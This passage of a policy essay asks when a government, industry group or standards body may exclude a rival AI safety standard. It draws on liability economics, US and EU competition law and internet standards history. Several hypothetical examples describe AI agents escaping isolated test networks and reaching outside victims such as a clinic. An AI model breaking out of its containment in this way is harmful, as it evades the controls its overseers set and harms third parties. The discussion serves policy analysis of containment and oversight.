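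Disclosure is the mildest remedy, but Weil and Arnold doubt that it is enough by itself. They note that decades of fairly clear climate science did not align fossil fuel companies' incentives with the public interest. Similarly, knowing that a developer used the filter rule wouldn't protect the clinic.

Combined with liability, however, disclosure could make a large difference. Suppose a rich developer expects to pay for only 10% of outsiders' losses, because most victims never learn who was responsible. Adopting the strict standard then saves it $22.5 million, too little to make it switch from the lax one. If the law made it notify everyone its agents had reached, and the share rose to 50%, the strict standard would save it $82.5 million and it would switch. A government should try combining disclosure with liability before excluding the lax standard, at least for accidents that developers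 can afford. The claim that milder remedies fall short is much stronger for harms that would bankrupt the developer, or that nobody could trace even with honest disclosure.

### What a requirement costs

A common requirement makes each developer spend the $40 million needed to follow it, and it also prevents people from trying something better. Weil and Arnold stress that officials would have to choose specific precautions while developers are still working out which ones are best.

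A developer might want to try a new isolation method for a year. If the method protects outsiders as well as the strict standard does, but for $10 million a year instead of $40 million, ten developers could each save $30 million a year, or $3 billion in total over ten years. If it is no better than the lax standard, the year's trial costs society $127.5 million. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the method has more than about a 4% chance of working. If all ten developers tried it at once, failure would cost ten times as much, and the chance of success would have to exceed about 30%. The other nine would probably learn little that they couldn't have learned from the first developer's trial.

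The value of experiments is therefore a good argument for exempting a few trials from a requirement, but a weaker one for having no requirement. The trial also has to produce evidence, and a year without accidents would provide little. A developer could learn more by planting known weaknesses in a sealed network and checking whether the new method contains an agent there. If the method failed, the agent wouldn't reach anyone outside the network, so the clinic wouldn't be part of an experiment it never agreed to.

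A requirement can encourage useful work. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that courts make mistakes, and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits discourages companies from starting new activities. A safety standard set in advance can reduce that fear if meeting it limits or removes liability. Weil and Arnold oppose such protection while little is known about the size of AI risks or how well precautions work. Weil's objection to liability shields for certified developers applies here too. Reducing the penalty for developers that comply would be a safer compromise than protecting them fully.

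Irreversible mistakes deserve extra weight. Suppose a lax standard might cause $10 billion of damage. If the damage built up evenly over ten years and a regulator noticed after three months, it could step in when the total had reached $250 million, so relatively little would be lost by waiting for evidence. If all the damage happened in one day, or came from released model weights that nobody can recall, the evidence would arrive too late to help.

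Howell could reasonably reply that a bad rule is also hard to undo, since people may never notice the loss of the better method it prevented. But a rule, unlike a death, can be reversed. That difference justifies acting on weaker evidence when a harm is both severe and permanent. Some evidence is still necessary, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any new method.

### When every developer makes the same mistake

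A more serious objection is that if a common requirement is wrong, it is wrong everywhere it applies. Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" for several systems failing together because they share a flaw.

If ten developers use different isolation methods, each with a 2% chance a year of failing because of a hidden flaw, there is an 18% chance a year that at least one agent escapes, but several escapes in the same year are unlikely. If they all use the same method, there is a 2% chance a year that all ten agents escape. The average is 0.2 escapes a year either way, so variety helps only if ten escapes together do more than ten times as much damage as one, perhaps because there aren't enough specialists to repair everything at once. This seems quite likely for attacks on hospitals or power supplies.

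A shared method can still be the better choice if it is much safer. If its chance of failing were 0.2%, each escape in a joint failure would have to do more than ten times the usual damage to cancel the benefit. A government can also require a minimum and let developers differ in everything else. If each developer added a second safeguard of its own choosing that failed one time in ten, a flaw in the shared method would release one agent on average instead of ten. Nor does the absence of a requirement guarantee variety. So many businesses already rely on a few models that CSIS worries about thousands of simultaneous losses.

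There are several ways to limit the damage from a wrong rule:

- **A sunset clause** ends the rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Trout recommends one for his insurance programme, on the model of American laws on terrorism and nuclear insurance. If the strict standard turned out to be useless, ten developers would waste $400 million a year on it, and a three-year limit would cap the waste at $1.2 billion. But a useful rule would also expire if its opponents managed to delay the vote.
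- **An outcome rule** states what developers must achieve and lets them decide how. For example, it could require that a skilled team fail to break out of the test network within two weeks. Developers could then use different methods, though, as with any shared test, one loophole could affect them all.
- **Scheduled revision** keeps the rule in force while officials compare it with new evidence every year or two. Agents can improve a great deal in that time, so a serious incident should trigger an early review.

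These measures work better together. A government could set an outcome rule, change the break-out test regularly and require lawmakers to renew the whole arrangement after five years. A bad rule could still do harm, but the measures make the objection less decisive when the alternative is to leave a known danger in place.

### Five questions before excluding a standard

No author discussed so far offers a single test for when to exclude a standard. The one below is assembled here from their arguments:

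1. Is the victim someone who didn't choose the standard?
2. Does the rival standard itself raise the risk?
3. Do milder remedies fail?
4. Do the gains from excluding it exceed the losses, including lost learning?
5. Is the limit the narrowest one that works?

The question about choice comes from Mill, and the one about risk comes from Shavell's discussion of causation. Shavell's four factors help decide whether milder remedies fail. The comparison of gains and losses comes from Coase, with Hayek's concern for undiscovered knowledge added. The demand for a narrow limit follows from that comparison, because forbidding more than necessary causes losses without protecting anyone.

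If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the rival standard should not be excluded, although a "no" to the last one may only mean that the government should choose a narrower limit. Whoever wants the exclusion should have to show that every answer is "yes". But developers hold much of the evidence about risk, and a developer that refuses to share it shouldn't benefit from the resulting doubt.

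**A weak misuse safeguard.** In the earlier example, the light standard left a 2% yearly chance of a grave attack and the strict one 1%, and the victims were strangers. Suppose an attack would cost them $10 billion, and the strict standard costs $60 million a year, including the value of legitimate requests it refuses. If it prevents half the attacks, it saves an expected $100 million a year and is worth requiring. If half of the thwarted attackers switch to another company's model, it saves only $50 million, and a developer would do more harm than good by adopting it alone. A common requirement would leave attackers no company with a lighter standard to switch to, so it can be justified even when no developer should adopt the strict standard alone. That justification fails if attackers can switch to freely available weights that the rule doesn't cover.

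Milder remedies look weak here because the damages could exceed what the developer and its insurer can pay, and victims would struggle to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the attacker. A narrow rule would apply only to models capable of helping with grave attacks. It would specify how long safeguards must withstand expert testers but let developers choose the method. It would also let approved security teams get help from these models during an attack, which Hugging Face couldn't get from commercial models in July. With those limits, and if attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere, a government may disallow the light standard for the most capable models.

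Suppose a developer wants to replace the human team that attacks its test network with an automated tool that attacks it continuously. Outsiders would suffer if the tool missed an open connection, but the fact that the tool is new doesn't show that it raises this risk. The hidden-connection test suggested earlier for checking verifiers could show whether it does. If the human team finds the open connection in 45 of 50 practice networks and the tool finds it in 46, there is no case for excluding the tool. If the tool finds it in only 30, the developer shouldn't rely on the tool alone.

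Until the results are known, the developer can use both the tool and the human team. Using both costs more for a few months, but it protects outsiders at least as well as the human team alone did and shows what the tool can do. A requirement that allowed only the human team would have prevented anyone from learning whether the tool was better.

**Incompatible reporting formats.** A government has no reason to exclude a developer's incident-reporting format just because other developers' software can't read it, even if every other developer would find a single format more convenient. The format doesn't make an agent more likely to escape, and most of the inconvenience falls on people in the industry. Where outsiders would benefit from combined reports, an adapter and a few required fields are enough.

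## When companies shut out a rival standard: competition law

Companies can also exclude a standard without government action. Suppose the developers that already follow the gap rule try to drive the filter rule out of use. They may sincerely want to protect the clinic, but they would also raise costs for every competitor that follows the cheaper rule, and nobody could vote them out if they were wrong about which standards to allow. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what they may do together.

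### From a missing endorsement to a boycott

Private obstruction takes at least five forms, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Form | Example | What a developer using the filter rule can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to endorse | A trade association recommends only the gap rule | Sell as before and argue its case |
| Refusing certification | A verifier won't certify the developer, however well its filters perform | Sell to customers who don't ask for that certificate |
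| Packing a committee | Competitors enrol their staff to vote the filter rule out of an industry standard | Use another standard, if customers accept it |
| Withholding an essential input | A large cloud provider won't rent it computing power | Look for another provider |
| Agreeing not to deal with non-adopters | All the large providers refuse together | Adopt the gap rule or close |

The filter rule saves a developer $3.1 million a year, so the developer has a real choice as long as the obstruction costs it less than that. Going without an endorsement will probably cost less. Going without a certificate may cost almost nothing if customers don't ask for one, or most of the developer's sales if they do. A boycott leaves the developer hardly any choice. A packed committee can do more damage than a refused certificate, because its decision affects everyone who uses the rival standard and looks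 like the considered view of experts.

### How American courts judge agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the two main ways courts apply it. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are so likely to do harm that courts usually treat them as illegal per se. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by pointing to its good effects.

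Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, deciding whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making products compatible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

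Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A cloud provider that turns a customer away on its own doesn't violate it, though the refusal could break a separate ban on monopolising a market. Federal agencies, state governments and private parties can sue, and private plaintiffs who win normally recover three times their losses.

### Safety as a reason for exclusion

Four Supreme Court decisions are especially useful for judging private groups that restrict competition in the name of safety or quality.

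Radiant Burners made a gas heater and twice asked the American Gas Association for its seal of approval. The association's members included gas utilities and makers of competing heaters. It refused both times, and the utilities then wouldn't supply gas for the heater. The company said its heater was safer and more efficient than some that had the seal, and that the association's tests followed no objective standard. Lower courts dismissed the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court revived it in 1961. The Court held that a joint refusal to supply the gas would be illegal per se if proven, so it didn't have to decide whether the heater was safe.

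The outcome might have been different if the association had only withheld its seal. In *Consolidated Metal Products* (1988), a maker of rods for oil-well pumps complained that the American Petroleum Institute had been slow to certify its product. A federal appeals court found no violation, because the institute hadn't stopped anyone from buying uncertified rods.

*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is the hardest case for companies that want to restrict competition for safety's sake. The society barred its members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would encourage careless work and endanger the public. People on a badly designed bridge are third parties in the same sense as the clinic, so the society was relying on an externality to defend its rule. The Court rejected the defence even under the rule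 of reason, which considers only an agreement's effects on competition. Anyone who thought competition itself was dangerous in some industry would have to ask Congress for an exemption. The society's ban was also very broad, covering even simple projects and experienced clients.

A group can abuse a good standard by misinterpreting it. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. A vice president of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chair of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He and the committee's chair helped draft a question to the society about such delays, and the chair then wrote the society's answer, which implied that the delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982 the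 Supreme Court held the society liable because the two volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that the society was best placed to prevent such abuse.

*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. It was cheaper to install than steel conduit, and a panel of the National Fire Protection Association had voted to allow it in the association's electrical code. Steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 meeting. The companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' fees and expenses, and won the vote 394 to 390.

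The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and there was a scientific basis for concern that burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in tall buildings. But none of their recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The Supreme Court left in place a verdict against Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit. A group can break the law by replacing expert judgment with paid votes, even if it is right about the danger.

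Allied Tube had argued that the vote was a form of lobbying, because many state and local governments adopt the code as law. The Court had ruled in *Noerr* (1961) that railroads could campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. Companies may generally ask a government for a rule even if they hope it will harm a competitor, unless the request is a sham. But the Court held in *Allied Tube* that this protection didn't cover a vote in a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. The steel companies could have taken their concerns about fumes directly to the governments that adopted the code. Askell and colleagues describe Microsoft taking a similar route when it called for a law that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition.

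### Standardisation agreements in the European Union

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone in the market can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. An agreement that fails one of these conditions doesn't necessarily break the law, but the companies then have to assess its effects.

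The guidelines list two kinds of agreement as serious restrictions, which need no proof of harmful effects. In one, an association of manufacturers sets a standard and pressures other companies not to market products that don't comply. In the other, existing producers collude to keep a new technology out of a standard. Under the guidelines, giving one organisation the exclusive right to test compliance may also restrict competition, though this can be justified for a limited time. A group of developers could therefore publish the gap rule and recommend it, but might break EU law by pressuring cloud providers to drop developers that don't follow it, or by letting only one verifier test compliance.

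EU law allows companies to defend even a serious restriction if they can show that it brings benefits, that the restriction is indispensable to those benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them and that competition survives. Under the guidelines' chapter on sustainability agreements, some benefits to society at large count, but only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers in the affected market. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, they would probably not count the clinic's protection as a benefit to the hospital that buys the agent. Companies would have a stronger argument if the restriction helped prevent a catastrophe that threatened most of a popular chatbot's subscribers along with everyone else.

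### Should companies decide which harms matter?

Both legal systems make it hard for private groups to justify excluding a rival on the grounds that the rival harms outsiders. The main argument for this is that such groups profit from finding a rival dangerous. They also don't answer to the companies they exclude or to the people they claim to protect. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs, and ran their own tribunals to decide who had broken the rules. The Supreme Court objected that the guild was acting as a kind of government.

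The same conflict of interest could arise in AI. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from July, points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected in September to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Gomez has an interest too, since he competes with those companies, but the people a standard excludes are often the best placed to notice the exclusion.

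Judges and competition officials also lack the expertise to decide whether a safety benefit is worth a loss of competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous comments from antitrust experts, one of whom thinks *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out such balancing. This expert also fears that if safety could excuse harm to competition, companies would soon ask officials to accept other social and economic goals as excuses.

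One reply is that government may act too late. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. If developers know that a practice is dangerous, waiting for a law leaves outsiders exposed to it.

But governments can sometimes act within days. In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then lifted them by the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and Anthropic's customers lost access to the models in the meantime. This suggests that the government can act quickly when it has the power to, though not necessarily carefully.

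Each developer can also adopt the gap rule for its own tests and publish its reasons without coordinating with anyone, which weakens the case for joint private action. Government delay is a better justification for companies to share an urgent warning than for them to agree to put a competitor out of business.

### The legal risk for AI developers

Felstead expects that most safety cooperation between AI developers, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports, would survive a challenge under the rule of reason. Developers may avoid it anyway, because even winning a lawsuit is expensive. Agreements to slow development are riskier. Felstead considers four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would pause related work.

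| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with no commitment | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because it limits output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises a common auditor to pause, even if another developer's model failed | Unclear, though independent auditing and objective tests would help |
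| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Anthropic's conditional promises about pausing resemble the voluntary version, as long as no competitor has agreed to do anything in return. Some of its customers now say that competitors have agreed. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a proposed class action (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They point to the day when Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with him. They accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, but deny that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

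That is very close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*, so the companies' best defence is probably that they never made an agreement. Praising an essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than signing a contract, and Altman's specific pledge concerned only outside evaluators. Still, the lawsuit shows that an official promise not to prosecute would only partly reassure developers, because it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

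The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection by requiring courts to judge qualifying joint research and standards development under the rule of reason. Participants in joint research who notify the authorities can also limit their liability to a plaintiff's actual losses, rather than three times that amount. But the law excludes agreements that restrict a participant's products, and its protection for standards organisations doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise describes existing protections for agreements to slow down as only partial. Felstead suggests exempting pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

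### Guidance or an exemption?

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes AI companies seeking a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

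American officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that requests for both regulation and an exemption alarmed him, because together they could protect large companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice (DOJ), thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a possible model, a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement covers the signs of an attack and ways to stop it, so it may be little help to companies discussing release dates or the pace of development.

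The two agencies also need to replace their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. They were working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines generally presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members together had no more than 20% of the market. The largest AI developers probably couldn't have relied on that presumption even before the withdrawal.

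A developer can meanwhile ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue over a proposed agreement. The department may decline to answer or change its mind later. Most of the Chamber's experts preferred this kind of guidance to an exemption, partly because officials can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt to attach it to this year's defence bill, and Bloomberg's source said it had been added. Congress was still working on the bill in late November. Such proposals are modelled on a 2015 law on sharing information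 about cyber threats. That law will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

An exemption for sharing information is much easier to defend than one for excluding competitors. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how an agent escaped, a small developer can still follow any standard it likes, and the clinic may be safer. The small developer could reasonably complain if the large companies didn't share the warning with it.

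### Refusing computing power to outsiders

Suppose four leading developers and three cloud providers agree on a safety standard that includes the gap rule. The providers will rent advanced computing power only to companies that follow the standard. Fifty smaller developers use the filter rule.

Whether the plan was legal would depend mainly on whether the providers had agreed with one another and how much computing power they controlled. If each provider had independently written the same condition into its contracts, there would be no agreement for Section 1 to forbid. A court might infer one, however, if a provider had refused profitable customers only after the others promised to do the same. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court limited per se treatment of groups that exclude a competitor, and asked whether the group had market power or controlled something the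 competitor needed. Three providers with 80% of the suitable computing power would resemble the gas utilities in *Radiant Burners*, while three with 15% would be more like a trade association that withholds its seal.

A court would also consider who gains from the plan. The four developers compete with the companies they would exclude, and a cloud provider may share their interest. Microsoft, for example, owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central. The group would have a better defence if it used objective tests, accepted other methods that worked equally well and let an independent panel hear appeals. But if the group controlled most of the computing power, an American court would probably still condemn the plan, and after *Professional Engineers* the clinic's safety would be a poor defence. In the EU, the plan looks like pressure on non-complying products, which the guidelines treat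 as a serious restriction.

Inc. Russia reports that eleven consumers sued Microsoft in 2025, claiming that its exclusive deal with OpenAI restricted access to computing power and made ChatGPT more expensive and worse. Microsoft replied that the partnership had encouraged innovation and competition. A developer shut out by such a deal could show its loss more directly than a subscriber could.

On the merits, the plan fails the test for excluding a standard because it is too broad. Suppose only five of the fifty smaller developers test agents that can break into other machines, and the other 45 make products like the contract assistant. Moving to the gap rule costs each developer an extra $4 million a year, or $200 million in total. It prevents $9.9 million in expected losses at each of the five, or $49.5 million in total, and nothing at the others. The plan therefore makes society $150.5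 million a year worse off. If it applied only to the five, it would cost $20 million and leave society $29.5 million better off, provided they didn't move to a foreign provider and keep the filter rule.

Waiting for a law that covers only the five would therefore cost $29.5 million a year. By these figures, letting the companies act now would be better than doing nothing only if the chance of their limiting the plan to those five were above about 84%. They have a reason to make the plan broader, since that would also raise the costs of 45 other potential competitors.

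Even the narrower plan might be illegal in the United States, because the people it protects are mostly outside the market in which it restricts competition. The members can lawfully seek the same protection in other ways. Each provider can independently require customers that test hacking agents to isolate their tests better, and the developers can show a government their evidence and ask it to impose the gap rule on everyone who runs such tests. If the government did so, a provider would not violate antitrust law by turning away a developer when the law required it to.

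## How standards bodies treat rival standards

A standards body can act against a rival standard sooner than cloud providers, which can shut out a standard only after someone has written it. The body can refuse to start work on the rival or to publish it. Most formal bodies prefer one standard for each purpose, mainly because that makes trade easier. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's main protocols, publishes rivals quite freely, but it is more demanding when a protocol could slow connections for people who don't use it.

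### Rules against duplication

A country can keep out foreign goods by writing product rules that only its own manufacturers meet. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should therefore base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Roberts and Ziosi describe this exception as broad. National standards bodies that accept the agreement's code of good practice must make every effort to avoid duplicating one another's work or that of international bodies.

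In November 2000, the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Coherence means that international bodies should cooperate and avoid overlap, so that their standards don't conflict. ISO/IEC (2019) recommend practices to their national members that support both these principles and the Code of Good Practice in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

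The principle of coherence, under which standards bodies should avoid overlap, doesn't settle which of two bodies should give way. The same decision includes a principle of effectiveness, under which standards shouldn't stifle innovation or harm fair competition. A body that rejects a rival to avoid overlap may therefore violate the effectiveness principle.

The European rule is much stricter. Once CEN or CENELEC begins preparing a European standard, its national members must stop work on conflicting national standards. When the European standard is ready, all members, even those that voted against it, must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by a set date.

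Suppose the German standards body had published the filter rule and the French one the gap rule. If CEN adopted the gap rule, the German body would have to withdraw the filter rule. Developers could still follow it, but nobody would keep it up to date. If CEN adopted the filter rule instead, the French body would have to withdraw the gap rule, even though it is stricter. This duty to withdraw applies regardless of which rule better protects the clinic. It doesn't apply to companies' own frameworks or to standards from bodies such as IEEE.

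The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) mostly approves standards that other organisations write. An organisation seeking approval must make a thorough, documented effort to resolve any conflict with an existing American National Standard, but the effort doesn't have to succeed. ANSI defines conflict from the viewpoint of someone who will use the standards. Two standards conflict if following one properly would prevent that person from following the other. The filter and gap rules conflict in this sense, because a test machine can't be both connected and disconnected. A light misuse standard and a strict one usually don't, because a developer that meets the strict one can meet both. ANSI's definition therefore leaves out the difference in strictness, which matters most to a victim of misuse.

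### How the IETF handles outside proposals

The IETF, whose internet protocols won out over OSI, publishes its standards in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which also includes work it hasn't endorsed from independent authors and a related research body. Alvestrand and Housley (2009), in *IESG Procedures for Handling of Independent and IRTF Stream Submissions*, explain how the IETF's steering group reviews these outside documents. Until 2004 the group often examined their full technical content, which took much of its time and delayed publication. It now checks only for conflict with the IETF's own work, normally within four weeks, and the series editor or the research body judges technical merit and possible harm to the internet.

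The steering group can find that a document doesn't conflict with IETF work, or that it is related to that work but can still be published. It can recommend a delay if publishing the document might disrupt a working group. It can also insist on full IETF review if the document breaks an IETF procedure or extends an IETF protocol in a way that requires this review.

The RFC series can include designs that the IETF has rejected. Photuris, a method for setting up encryption keys, was published after IKE, the method the IETF had chosen. Alvestrand and Housley think such documents can be valuable, provided readers can't mistake them for the IETF's choice. But in 2003, the steering group opposed a proposal to reuse part of a packet's header that already had a defined meaning. It expected faults that would be hard to trace and recommended against publication, and the editor agreed.

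A delay can still hurt a rival if adopters commit to the official protocol in the meantime. But the author can publish elsewhere, and nobody has to stop using the design. In *Clarifying and Updating the Document Conflict Review Procedure*, Klensin (2018) complained instead that the procedure kept the steering group from expressing its opinions adequately. He proposed an update, but the draft expired.

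### Protocols that slow down everyone else

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, and a router that receives more packets than it can pass on drops some of them. In the mid-1980s, computers made this worse by resending packets unnecessarily, and the amount of useful data getting through collapsed. The engineer Van Jacobson addressed this by making TCP, the dominant protocol for sending data, slow down when packets go missing. In *Congestion Control Principles*, Floyd (2000) warns that newer protocols without such a mechanism could cause another collapse.

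She reports a simulation in which three TCP senders share a link with a fourth sender that never slows down. The final link to the fourth sender's recipient has only about 9% of the shared link's capacity. The figures below are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

| Fourth sender transmits | Its recipient gets | TCP recipients get | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
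| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 65.7 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

The fourth sender gets no more data through by transmitting fifteen times as much, but the others lose almost all their capacity. Its packets crowd the shared link before a router further along discards most of them. Giving each sender an equal quarter of the link would protect the TCP users, but the fourth sender would still waste about two-thirds of its quarter.

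The TCP users had no say in the fourth sender's protocol, so their loss is an externality. A selfish sender can often gain. Floyd describes how a company could advertise a "faster TCP" that slows down less than others do. If competitors copied it, the internet could become permanently congested.

The IETF therefore standardises how TCP reduces its speed, but leaves companies free to vary details that have little effect on compatibility or performance. Floyd quotes IETF criteria for protocols that send the same data reliably to many recipients. Under these criteria, protocols that behave more aggressively than TCP face "a great burden of proof" that they don't threaten the network. In the five-question test for excluding an AI standard, the burden falls on whoever wants the exclusion. The IETF instead places it on those who propose the protocol, but only when the protocol shows a measurable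 sign of danger.

However, the IETF can't stop anyone from using a protocol. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, 2025), which updated the IETF's guidance, describes two methods that spread without its prior approval. A research paper described CUBIC in 2008, and Linux made it the default. A significant share of TCP connections already used it by the time its developers submitted a draft in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. Google's BBR also spread widely. Its first version caused sustained packet loss when several BBR connections shared a link with small buffers, a problem that later versions fixed. Google improved BBR by using it, as Hayek might have predicted, but doing so exposed other people's traffic to the early version's faults.

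Under the 2025 guidance, the IETF must consider whether a new method would harm other traffic more than existing standards do, including by causing delays and lost packets. The method doesn't have to be as gentle as existing ones. If it is meant for general use but lacks evidence from use across the internet, it can only have experimental status. People shouldn't make an experimental method the default, and should use it only where they are measuring its effects and can switch it off.

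*Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* argues for a stronger remedy, in which routers restrict large senders that take a disproportionate share of a congested link. This would obstruct some protocols, but quite narrowly, because routers would act on how a sender behaves during congestion. They would not restrict a sender using the same protocol on an empty link.

Some of these worries may have been excessive. Floyd cites a recommendation that a web browser open no more than two connections to a server, since opening many is another way to take extra capacity. Browser makers later settled on about six, and the IETF dropped the specific limit in 2014. The internet kept working, so a limit that seems prudent may turn out stricter than necessary.

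### One label with two meanings

A rival protocol can also cause harm if machines process its messages as if they belonged to the original. The IETF's MPLS attaches a short label to each packet, which routers use to determine where to send it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adapted MPLS for telephone companies' networks and called its version T-MPLS. *Uncoordinated Protocol Development Considered Harmful* (Bryant and Morrow, 2009) describes disputes over the meaning of a reserved label and over the counter that stops packets from circling forever. If two versions use the same identifier, a router can't determine which version's rules to apply.

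Designers sometimes argue that two such versions will never interact. Bryant and Morrow reject this because nobody can guarantee that two networks will never connect, especially when equipment fails. Anthropic and Irregular made a similar mistake when both thought their test environment was sealed.

The ITU abandoned T-MPLS, and a joint team designed a replacement, which took a lot of experts' time. Bryant and Morrow conclude that only one organisation should control the meaning of a protocol. They considered the IETF the proper authority over MPLS, which isn't surprising because they were writing for the Internet Architecture Board, which is closely tied to the IETF. But they also report that in 1994 the IETF wrongly stated that data sent over certain optical networks didn't need scrambling. Some data was lost or misread until telecommunications experts helped correct the standard.

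Control over a protocol's meaning is a limited restriction, since the ITU could still design its own protocol under a different identifier. Something similar happened in 2012, after a further dispute over maintenance tools for the joint protocol. The ITU approved its own tools, and the IETF gave them a separate code so that equipment could distinguish the two kinds.

AI standards could use the same precaution for important terms. If "isolated" meant filtered in one standard and disconnected in another, a verifier could truthfully certify a test network as isolated while a customer believed it had no internet connection. The two standards could coexist safely if each certificate specified which meaning applied.

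### A second format for office documents

In 2006, ISO and IEC approved OpenDocument, an office document format that Sun and IBM supported. Later that year, the industry body Ecma adopted Microsoft's rival format, Office Open XML (OOXML), as a standard. Ecma then submitted the roughly 6,000-page text to JTC 1, the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, under a fast-track procedure.

National bodies had 30 days to identify contradictions between OOXML and existing standards. Many objected, but the ballot went ahead. OOXML needed support from two-thirds of the participating members that voted, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against it. In September 2007 it failed on both counts, with 53% support and 26% against. Several countries changed their votes after a five-day meeting in Geneva to revise the text, and OOXML passed in March 2008 with 75% support and 14% against.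 Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully.

Opponents of OOXML said a second format would force software makers to support both it and OpenDocument, and that OOXML preserved quirks of old Microsoft programs, such as treating 1900 as a leap year. Supporters replied that OpenDocument couldn't represent everything in the huge number of existing Microsoft Office files. Both arguments mainly concern burdens on adopters. The two sides also had commercial interests, because some governments had begun to require open formats. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes, much as steel companies had once recruited voters against plastic conduit. Microsoft called the offer a mistake, and the Swedish institute annulled its vote because one company had voted twice.

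A few outsiders could also lose, such as someone who receives a government form in a format she didn't choose and her software can't open. But the government could send a copy in another format or provide a converter, so her difficulty is a poor reason to reject the standard. Microsoft itself added OpenDocument support to Office in 2009. The more serious objection was to the procedure, since a national committee could hardly check 6,000 pages properly in a five-month ballot.

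### China's wireless security standard

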